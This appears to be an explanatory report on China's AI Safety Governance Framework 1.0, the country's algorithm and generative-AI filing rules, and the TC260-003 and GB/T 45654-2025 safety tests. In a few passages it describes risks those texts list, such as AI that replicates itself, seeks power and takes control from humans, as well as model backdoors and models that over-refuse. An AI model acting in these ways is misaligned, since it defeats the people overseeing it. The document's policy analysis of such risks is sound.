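# China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 and its relation to binding AI rules and standards

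## What Framework 1.0 is and where it ranks among Chinese rules

The AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 is a Chinese policy document that lists risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and proposes measures against them. A standards committee, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), published it on 9 September 2024. China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, which produce text, images or sound on request. The framework did not replace those rules or add any duties to them. It matters mainly as an early sign of what Chinese standard-setters and regulators might do next. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 followed in September 2025 and September 2026.

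### The committee, the regulator and the word *anquan*

TC260 drafts China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. Formally it belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the agency in charge of national standards, but for AI its more important tie is to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place the committee under the CAC, which they describe as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is a Communist Party office as well as a state one. It signs some documents under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, as it did for a 2024 plan for AI standards that is available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). (CSET is the Center for Security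 and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese policy texts.)

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. TC260 used "Safety" in its English title, while China Daily's launch report and Haynes Boone's law firm alert, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), used "Security". Either translation is acceptable, and TC260's own English text uses both. The framework lists hidden software backdoors and foreign restrictions on chip exports alongside biased outputs and AI that escapes human control. This mix would look odd under the usual English heading of "AI safety", but the double meaning of *anquan* explains it.

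### Eight ranks of rules

How strongly a Chinese text on AI binds companies depends on who issued it and in what form. The table lists the kinds of text from most to least binding.

| Rank | Issued by | Binding? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 |
| State Council regulation | State Council (the central government) | Yes | Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, with an article on training data for generative AI |
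| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Yes | Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023 |
| Agency notice | One or more ministries or agencies | Yes, but it cannot create penalties | Labelling Measures of 2025 |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Yes, because laws require compliance | GB 45438-2025, on how to label AI-generated content |
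| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Formally voluntary | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |
| TC260 technical document | TC260 | Not in itself | TC260-003, on tests for generative AI services |
| Guidance | Any of these bodies | No | Framework 1.0 |

Standards do not fit neatly into this ranking because they are not legislation. The Cybersecurity Law makes mandatory standards binding. Article 11 requires everyone who builds or runs a network, or provides services through one, to follow the mandatory requirements of national standards, and Article 24 extends this obligation to network products and services. In July 2026 the standards authorities approved a project for a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The CAC oversees the project and China Mobile leads the drafting,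 according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心.

Lower-ranked documents also differ in authorship. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* credits the draft national standard to the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration. A TC260 technical document comes from the committee alone. It can still carry weight in practice, because a regulator can use a formally voluntary text as its benchmark. TC260-003 is the clearest example.

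The Framework's place at the bottom is slightly uncertain. TC260 spoke of "technical guidance" when it launched version 1.0, in a statement reported by China Daily. A year later, the release announcement for version 2.0, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reproduces in English, called that version a "technical document" of the committee. Under that label, the Framework would share a rank with TC260-003. The difference matters little, because TC260-003 has a number and requirements specific enough for a company to pass or fail, and Framework 1.0 has neither.

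### The top rank: one article on AI, and no AI Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. They include the law's first article on AI, Article 20. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), both sentences of the article have "the state" as their subject, and neither puts a duty on developers. Under the article, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision, and promotes the use of AI. It also supports the use of AI to defend networks. The phrase about monitoring and supervision could serve as a statutory basis for later rules, but those rules would still need drafting.

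The same amendment did raise the maximum fines for breaking existing duties. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan (about US$286,000) for ordinary network operators whose failures have grave consequences, such as a large-scale data leak. For operators of critical information infrastructure, such as energy, transport and finance networks, it rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan where the consequences are especially grave. An AI company that runs an online service is also a network operator, so the fines probably matter more to it than Article 20 does.

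The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards a draft of a dedicated AI Law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). By October 2025, Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) described the project as stalled and interpreted the cybersecurity law's new AI article as part of a shift towards a more flexible set of rules.

In 2026 the project revived, at least in official statements. In its legislative plan, published on 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature was more cautious in its own plan of the same day. It told the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and said the Standing Committee would schedule a review if circumstances allowed. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning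 agency, mentioned the AI Law by name and said the agency would speed up its passage, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Another official of the agency made a similar promise on 3 November. China still had no national law specifically on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day. On 6 November the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists no AI Law among the results.

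Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends China's delay in writing a unified AI law in a 2026 Legal Daily (法治日报) interview, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法*. He argues that China should regulate field by field first and write a unified law when conditions are ripe. Uses of AI differ so much between industries that an early general law would contain little more than empty principles, whereas court cases and local experiments can supply material for a better one. Under this approach, the general laws on data and cybersecurity and, below them, the departmental rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI continue to regulate AI, as they did when TC260 wrote the Framework.

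### What the Framework contains

In the opening lines, TC260 says Framework 1.0 is meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, international organisations, companies, researchers and individuals. The Initiative is a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. In the short chapter of principles that follows, TC260 gives priority to innovation and promises to adjust its measures as the risks change.

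The core of Framework 1.0 is a list of 26 risks in seven groups. Thirteen are "inherent" in the technology, meaning they come from flaws in models, data or systems. The other thirteen arise when people use the technology carelessly or with bad intent.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | 6 | Opaque reasoning, bias, theft of model parameters, invented facts |
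| Inherent: data | 4 | Unlawful collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
| Inherent: AI systems | 3 | Backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, loss of access to foreign chips |
| Application: cyberspace | 5 | False content, staff who enter secrets into a chatbot, automated cyberattacks |
| Application: real world | 3 | Failures in finance or transport, help with crime, help with weapons of mass destruction |
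| Application: cognitive | 2 | "Information cocoons" (feeds that show people only what suits them), cognitive warfare |
| Application: ethical | 3 | Discrimination, upheaval in the social order, AI beyond human control |

The two categories overlap, since discrimination appears in both. TC260 places loss of control, which it describes as a system copying itself and gathering resources, under the ethics of application. That behavior is more a property of the system than a way of using it.

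TC260 sets out 21 technical countermeasures to these risks, grouped under the same seven headings. Some would change much more than others. One calls for excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data, which a developer could do immediately. Another calls for secure development standards that remove "as many security flaws and discrimination tendencies" as possible, and this one countermeasure is meant to address five of the six risks from models and algorithms.

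Ten governance measures come next, most of them tasks for government and industry together:

- manage AI applications by type and level of risk, including a register for some systems;
- make AI services traceable, with digital certificates and labels on their output;
- improve the rules on data security and personal information;
- build a system for responsible research, with ethics reviews, copyright arrangements and good training data;
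- secure the supply chain through open-source software and jointly developed chips;
- organise and carry out research on explainability;
- share information on threats and prepare for emergencies;
- train AI safety specialists;
- promote public education, industry self-regulation and a channel for complaints;
- cooperate abroad, including on an AI institution within the United Nations.

The last chapter has guidelines for four groups: developers of models and algorithms, service providers, users in key areas such as government and critical infrastructure, and general users. Developers should test regularly and be able to roll back a commercial product to an earlier version. Providers should monitor risks in real time. Users in key areas should record when staff reject an AI decision and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. The advice for general users includes reading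 the terms of service and protecting minors from addiction.

A closing table matches risks to measures. The last risk in the catalogue is that AI becomes uncontrollable. TC260 describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The table matches this risk to one countermeasure, 4.2.4(b), under which AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety or health should have efficient emergency controls. The next column lists five governance measures, from tiered management to international cooperation, which are the same for all thirteen application risks.

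That countermeasure is thin for so large a danger, because it depends on where a system is used rather than what it can do. A very capable model still in its developer's laboratory would fall outside it. The governance measure on threat-sharing and emergency response seems more relevant, but TC260 tied it to backdoor and supply chain risks. The guidelines come closest to addressing the danger, advising users in key areas to keep AI under human authorisation and control, but the table omits them.

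### Why it binds nobody

A company breaks no rule by ignoring Framework 1.0. The text has no penalties, names no authority to enforce it, and lacks the number that a national standard would have. Even its firmest passages use "should", and in the governance chapter the subject is usually "we", as in "we should register AI systems" above a certain capacity. Such sentences propose future policy and don't require the owners of those systems to do anything. The law firm Haynes Boone calls the framework non-binding guidance, and Zhang, counsel at Fieldfisher, says it is not a law while discussing how it may affect future AI legislation.

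Some passages nevertheless refer to duties that are already binding under other rules. On personal data, TC260 calls on those who handle training data and user inputs to respect users' existing legal rights, including the rights to know and to choose. If training data includes sensitive personal information or "important data", a legal category covering data that affects national security or the public interest, they should follow existing regulations. Cross-border AI services should comply with the rules on cross-border data flows, and models and algorithms supplied abroad should comply with export controls.

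TC260 names no statute at any of these points. The obligations come mainly from the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law, both of 2021, and the Export Control Law of 2020, and the Framework does not change their force. Likewise, the Framework advises providers to promptly report security incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities, but the Cybersecurity Law already requires such reports from network operators and from providers of network products and services. A compliance officer can use these passages as reminders but has to look up the duties elsewhere. The closing table is little help because it lists the clause on cross-border data and export control as a remedy for poisoned or improper training data, which is hard to explain.

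### Foreign governments or Chinese firms?

If the Framework binds nobody, its value as evidence of what Chinese regulators intend depends on whom TC260 wrote it for. It is closer to a work plan if TC260 wrote it for Chinese ministries and companies. If TC260 wrote it for foreign governments, it is diplomacy, and its paragraph on uncontrollable AI may be weak evidence of regulators' intentions.

One reason to think Framework 1.0 is aimed at a foreign audience is its stated purpose, which is to promote a diplomatic initiative, the Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 also released an official English translation with the Chinese text. The Framework borrows phrasing from the Initiative as well. Its description of AI as a new area of human development, its formula about common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security, and its warning about interference in other countries' internal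 affairs all have close counterparts in the Initiative's Chinese text, 网信中国's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023). Chinese commentary has also leaned toward this reading. China Daily presented version 2.0 under the heading "China solution" and cited a professor who saw it as a signal of China's resolve to safeguard AI security.

Sheehan and Singer consider this evidence in an article about version 2.0, but conclude that the Framework mainly gives the Chinese bureaucracy a roadmap, and that abroad it lets China lead by example without preparing any particular agreement. They give two reasons. First, in January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 issued a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and within nine months some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Second, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre, another body under the CAC,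 released version 2.0 at a domestic event, the CAC's annual China Cybersecurity Week, even though the United Nations General Assembly met the following week and China presented a different AI initiative there. TC260 had also released version 1.0 at Cybersecurity Week, in Guangzhou in 2024.

The contents of version 1.0 support their reading. Only one of the ten governance measures concerns foreign relations, and all the guidelines address people who build, sell or use AI. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the document as applying mainly to the private sector. The strongest evidence for the domestic case is the record of standards that followed, but that evidence rests on labelling, where China's regulators already wanted control over online content. Those standards are much weaker evidence that regulators meant to act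 on the warning about AI that seizes control from humans.

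## The filing rules of 2022 and 2023 and the Framework's proposal to register AI systems

When TC260 proposed in September 2024 that China register its most capable AI systems, companies had already been filing algorithms with the CAC for two and a half years. They did so under three departmental rules: one on recommendation algorithms, one on synthetic media, and the Interim Measures on generative AI. The rules overlap, so a single chatbot can fall under all three.

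The 2022 and 2023 rules both require a company to file, and to assess the security of its service, if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means the power to shape what people think or to get them to act together. A separate CAC regulation on security assessments defines these services as forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming, information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat), plus any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, by Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao, advises companies to read this definition broadly. In their experience, any service that supplies information to the public may count.

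### Recommendation algorithms (March 2022)

The CAC, the ministries of industry and public security, and the market regulator issued the algorithm recommendation provisions on 31 December 2021, effective 1 March 2022. In the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Translation*, Article 2 applies the provisions to online information services in mainland China that use algorithms for personalised recommendation, ranking, search filtering, or dispatching and decision-making, or that use "generative or synthetic" algorithms. Because of that last category, the provisions apply to chatbots as well as to the news feeds and shopping apps their name suggests.

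Under Article 24, a provider that meets the public opinion test must file within 10 working days of starting the service. It submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. It must report any change within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number (Article 25), which the provider must display on its website or app. As written, this is only a check that the papers are complete. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment, and regulators can also carry out their own assessments.

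Some duties apply whether or not a provider has to file. Article 17 gives users a right to either recommendations that ignore their personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns recommendation off. Users can also delete the tags the service uses to profile them. Other articles prohibit using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and require platforms that dispatch workers, such as food delivery companies, to protect those workers' pay and rest.

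The fines for breaking these rules are small. If a provider fails to file or to offer the switch, and no other law sets a penalty, regulators first issue a warning and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they suspend updates to the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 31). Serious cases of filing with false documents carry fines in the same range. Article 31 does not cover failure to carry out a security assessment, and Article 32 leaves the penalty for that to other laws and rules.

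### Synthetic media (January 2023)

The CAC and the ministries of industry and public security issued the deep synthesis provisions. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) says they were issued on 25 November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023. The definition of "deep synthesis" in Article 23 extends beyond deepfakes to almost anything a generative model produces, including answers in a dialogue, synthetic speech, music, images and virtual scenes.

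The main difference from the 2022 rule is who has duties. AGORA's full English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) distinguishes the provider of a service from its "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind it. Both have to file under Article 19. Article 13 also requires app stores to check whether a deep synthesis service has done its assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove it if it has broken the rules.

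Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish information (Article 9). They must review users' inputs and the system's outputs, by machine or by hand, and keep a database of features that help identify illegal or harmful content (Article 10). When they find such content, they must deal with it, keep records and report it.

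Article 14 requires a company that offers face or voice editing to prompt its users to notify the person whose face or voice they are changing and to get that person's separate consent. It does not require the company to verify that the user asked. Article 15 requires a security assessment of tools that generate or edit faces and voices, or that create other material which might affect national security or the national image. The company can do this assessment itself or hire a professional body. The provisions also require labels on some synthetic content, and the Labelling Measures of 2025 later set out this duty in detail.

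The 2022 deep synthesis provisions set no fines of their own. Article 22 refers to the penalties in existing laws, with heavier ones for violations that have serious consequences. Article 21 lets regulators require a company to stop updating its content or registering new users if they find a relatively large security risk.

### Generative AI services (August 2023)

Seven agencies signed the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They were the CAC, the state planning agency, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI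 without offering it to the public there.

The CAC's draft of April 2023 was stricter. It would have required a security assessment before any public launch, as the Library of Congress (2023) noted, whereas Article 17 of the final text limits the duty to services that meet the public opinion test. PwC China's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) describes other ways the agencies relaxed the draft. They deleted the mention of research and development from its scope. Providers no longer had to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, only to take effective measures to improve it. The agencies also removed the draft's fines and its requirement to verify users' identities, although removing the identity requirement probably makes little practical difference while Article 9 of the deep synthesis provisions applies to the same chatbots.

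The duties on content remained strong. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. It also requires measures against discrimination at each stage, from choosing the training data to running the service. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it cannot blame the user alone for an illegal answer. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report the matter.

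Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Any foundation model they build on must also come from a lawful source. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask about the origin, size and types of the training data and how people labelled it.

Articles 16 and 17 matter most for the comparison with the Framework. Article 16 requires the competent departments to write rules or guidelines that regulate generative AI by type and grade in the industries they oversee. Article 17 requires services that meet the public opinion test to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions.

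Article 21 first applies the penalties in existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose fines rose in January 2026. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against an unlawful service from abroad, which in practice means blocking it.

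### What a start-up has to file

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou offers the public a chatbot that also generates images. Instead of training its own model, it pays another Chinese company for access through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The start-up is still a provider under Article 22 of the Interim Measures, which includes anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service. The chatbot is also a deep synthesis service, and it uses a generative algorithm in the sense of the 2022 provisions.

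*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, describes two procedures, one for algorithms and one for generative AI services. The second has a full version, called filing, and a lighter version, called registration, for services that directly call a model its developer has already filed.

| Step | With whom | What the start-up submits |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | CAC, through a national online system | A signed undertaking, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text for publication |
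| Registration of the service | The CAC's provincial office | A form, the user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts |
| Security assessment | The start-up carries it out | No assessment report with the registration |

Some test accounts have the start-up's own content filters and others don't, so that officials can see how much of the safety comes from the model and how much from the filters. After approval, the start-up gets a number, which it must display with the name of the underlying model.

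If the supplier had not filed, the start-up would need the full version. The provincial office would check the documents and test the service, then send the case to the CAC in Beijing, which would review both again. A company that fails has to revise its documents or adjust the model and apply again. This is much closer to a licence than the clerical check in the 2022 provisions, even though Article 17 mentions only an assessment and an algorithm filing. The full version also requires an assessment report, and the tests behind it are now covered by a national standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). A start-up that retrains the supplier's model instead of just calling it should probably expect to need the full version too.

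### What happens to companies that skip a step

The start-up risks a warning and then a fine of at most 100,000 yuan if it skips the algorithm filing. Losing the service would harm it more, and this has happened to a very similar company. On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten enforcement cases, which Xinhua reproduced. One concerned a company in Sichuan whose WeChat mini-program offered AI chat and image generation. The company had not labelled the output or met the requirements for a security assessment, and the authorities ordered the mini-program offline.

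A second company, in Jiangsu, ran two websites that resold access to several large models through their APIs and offered dialogue and question answering. It had not carried out a security assessment either. The local office issued a warning, ordered the company to correct the problem and told it to deal strictly with the staff responsible. The case shows that companies on the lighter track must still carry out the assessment, even though they do not have to submit a report on it.

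The CAC had made a similar announcement a year earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* records ten cases from 16 September 2025, one of which involved the security assessment for deep synthesis. The regulator picked these examples for publicity, so they don't show how often it punishes companies. It reported no fines in the two AI cases of 2026, and it cited missing assessments and labels rather than missing filings.

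The registers are growing quickly. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in ten months while filings rose by two thirds, which suggests that much of the growth comes from companies that, like the start-up, build on models others have filed.

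### What measure 5.1 would add

In 5.1, the first of the Framework's ten governance measures, TC260 proposes classifying and grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and building a testing and assessment system around the levels of risk. It also proposes requirements for particular users and situations, to prevent abuse. Systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" should be registered, as should those used in specific industries and sectors. Registered systems should have safety protection throughout their life, from design and research to maintenance.

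TC260's grading proposal restated an earlier, unfinished plan. Article 23 of the algorithm recommendation provisions announced a graded system in 2022, based on factors such as influence on public opinion, the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm interferes with users' behaviour. Article 16 of the Interim Measures repeated the plan for generative AI.

The proposal to register systems by capability or sector was new. Zhang, the Fieldfisher lawyer, notes that the existing requirements may only allow registration of systems that affect public opinion, and thinks the proposal could extend registration to finance, education and healthcare. For instance, a bank's internal model for approving loans doesn't influence public debate or give the public a way to express opinions, but its errors can do considerable harm.

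The same gap exists for the most capable models. If a company trains a very powerful model and uses it only in-house, to write software or run research, Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts it because the public has no access. The other two rules regulate internet information services, and a model on a company's internal network is hard to describe as one. General laws on data and cybersecurity still apply, but none of the three rules requires the company to file the model or assess its security. By contrast, a simple chatbot on a WeChat mini-program needs both a registration and an assessment.

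This fits the purpose of the rules. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns. A model that does not interact with the public does not threaten that control. It could still copy itself, help with a cyberattack or escape its operators, all risks the Framework lists, and a register based on influence over public opinion is unsuited to finding such a model.

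The gap remains even though a leading developer usually wants customers and will have to file when it launches a public service. That filing comes at the end of development and doesn't cover any stronger model the developer may be keeping back. TC260's wording also covers design and research, so a register based on it could in principle include a model before release.

As drafted, though, measure 5.1 is too vague to apply. TC260 gives no number for the threshold, names no industries and does not say who would keep the register. It also leaves unclear what the threshold would measure. "Computing" capacity could mean the computing power used to train a system or to run it, while "reasoning" capacity suggests test scores. A well-designed small model may score higher on tests than an inefficient large one, and a company could choose its design to stay below whichever threshold the regulators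 set.

### Risk grading since 2024

TC260 developed the grading part of the measure in Framework 2.0, in September 2025. Systems are graded by how intelligent they are, what people use them for, and on what scale. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the five resulting risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Intelligence is the important addition, since the 2022 grading factors included reach and influence but not the system's capability.

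Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. SESEC gives its title as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. If the title is a good guide, the standard will grade uses of AI and may do little to grade a powerful model that has no defined use yet. Sheehan and Singer call the underlying scheme relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and note that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. A grading method also creates no duty to register anything. To create one, a ministry would have to write a rule that attaches consequences to the grades, or the authorities would have to make the standard mandatory and add registration requirements to it.

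As of December 2026, Chinese law sets no capability threshold. The CAC's November notice directs providers to file or register if their services have public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities, the same test as in 2022. New binding rules continue to target particular uses of AI. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) traces this pattern from the algorithm provisions onwards.

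The newest rules are interim measures on human-like interactive services, such as AI companions. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the industry digest *网信产业动态周报*. The CAC's draft of December 2025, which the news site Huanqiu republished, covered products that imitate human personality, thought patterns and ways of communicating to interact emotionally with the public in mainland China. The draft resembles the part of measure 5.1 about requirements for specific situations, but its scope again depends on whether a service is offered to the public, not on how capable the model is. One human-like interactive service was among the 133 services that completed filing with the CAC in September and October 2026.

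## The safety tests for generative AI in TC260-003 and the 2025 national standard

The Interim Measures require providers of some generative AI services to carry out a security assessment but do not explain how. TC260 published a method on 29 February 2024 in TC260-003, a technical document with test procedures and pass marks. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Both are formally voluntary, but a company can hardly avoid them if it wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

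### How a voluntary text gained force

TC260-003 gets its force from the filing procedure. Under Chapter 4, in CSET's translation, providers should assess themselves by the methods in Chapter 9 when they file, and submit the report. TC260 also offers the document to regulators as a reference for judging how safe a service is. A company that ignores TC260-003 breaks no law, but gives the CAC a reason to reject its legally required filing. Most of the papers listed in Guangzhou's filing guide are ones a company produces by following TC260-003.

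Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* distinguishes Chinese technical documents that promote good industry practice from those that regulators want and support. Companies widely follow the latter, even without legal force, and Geopolitechs includes TC260-003 among them. When TC260-003 came out, it was the only official text specifically on generative AI security.

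TC260 lets companies do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency. They record whether the service conforms to each provision, and they can depart from a provision if they prove that another measure has the same effect. A company that misses some requirements reports that it has "partially met" them and explains how it will meet the rest. TC260 does not say whether officials should reject such a report. When a company does its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for security and legal matters must sign the report.

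### The 31 risks and the question banks

Nearly every test refers to a list of 31 risks in Appendix A. Companies have to build a library of keywords and several banks of test questions based on this list, with a minimum number of keywords or questions for many of the risks.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Keywords per risk | Content questions per risk | Questions to refuse per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
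| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
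| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or counselling | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |

The keyword library should contain at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. The bank of content questions should contain at least 2,000 questions and be updated monthly. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500 keywords and 1,130 content questions, so companies decide how to distribute the rest. Three quarters of those 1,130 questions cover socialist values and discrimination.

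TC260 generally uses "should" for the size requirements and "shall" for the pass rates. Under Chapter 9, a company that doesn't meet a "should" requirement can still report full compliance.

Two smaller banks, of 500 questions each, test which questions a model refuses. One contains questions the model must refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it must answer, about China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without this second bank, a model could do well by refusing to discuss China. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* gives the same explanation for the limit on refusals.

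Press reports have confused these banks. The 2,000 in the headline of 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) comes from the content bank, where a model may answer as long as the answer is acceptable. A news report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* describes a 5 percent limit on refusals for all questions, but the limit applies only to the bank of questions a model must answer.

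### A start-up takes the tests

Suppose the Guangzhou start-up decides to train its own model and considers using posts copied from a web forum. TC260-003 requires it to assess each source before collecting anything, and to check the data again afterwards. The start-up may not use a source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks. If it samples 500 posts and finds 30 bad ones, the rate is 6 percent and it has to give up the forum. At 4 percent, it could use the forum but would still have to filter out the bad posts before training.

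The start-up then finds better sources, trains the model and runs the remaining tests.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Start-up's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 3,880 items (97%) | Pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable | 98.5% | Pass |
| Answers to content questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 920 answers (92%) | Pass |
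| Questions it must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) | Pass |
| Questions it must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 24 refused (8%) | Fail |

The start-up has to run the content test three times, once each with human reviewers, keywords, and a classification model, which is software that sorts text into categories. It has to score at least 90 percent on each run. TC260 defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing, so a company should not be able to pass by putting a strict filter on a bad model.

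A start-up's model could fail the safety tests by refusing too many harmless questions, such as questions about Chinese history that contain a blocked name. The start-up would then have to retrain or adjust the model, or report that it has only partially met the requirements.

Because the pass marks are averages over all risks, a model could also pass both tests while failing completely on a subject the authorities care about a great deal. Suppose the model gives an unacceptable answer to every question about separatism. If the start-up has written only the minimum of 50 content questions on that risk, a random sample of 1,000 from its bank of 2,000 will include about 25 of them, which lowers the model's score by 2.5 percentage points. In the refusal test, the same weakness lowers the score by about 4 points, within the allowance of 5. Officials run their own tests when a company files, which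 makes such a failure less likely to go unnoticed.

### What changed in the national standard

The 2025 standard keeps the 31 risks, the size of the question banks and all the pass marks. In CSET's translation, the introduction states that the standard supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. The standard drops the explicit instruction to submit a report, but the Guangzhou guide still requires one for a full filing.

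| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in the model | No specific check | Regular inspections and repair |
| Models that run on a user's device | No specific rules | Official activation, content checks, logs and updates |
| Assessment methods | Mainly samples and pass rates | Detailed checks of records, systems and staff |
| Foundation models from other companies | Only filed models allowed | No such rule |
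| Information blocked under Chinese law or policy | Banned from training data | No separate ban |
| Supply of chips and software | Company must assess its security | No such rule |
| Deception, self-replication, biological and chemical weapons | Company must pay attention to these risks | Not mentioned |

A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. Companies now have to inspect for backdoors regularly and deal with any they find, for example by training the model further. A model on a phone can work offline, where the company's servers cannot check its answers, so the rules for on-device models require the phone to have its own keyword filter and safety logs, and to receive updates when it reconnects.

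The new assessment methods fill 25 pages of the translation. For each requirement, they specify which documents to examine, how many samples to take and what result counts as compliant. Some checks include interviews, for instance with the person responsible for intellectual property and the staff who monitor the service.

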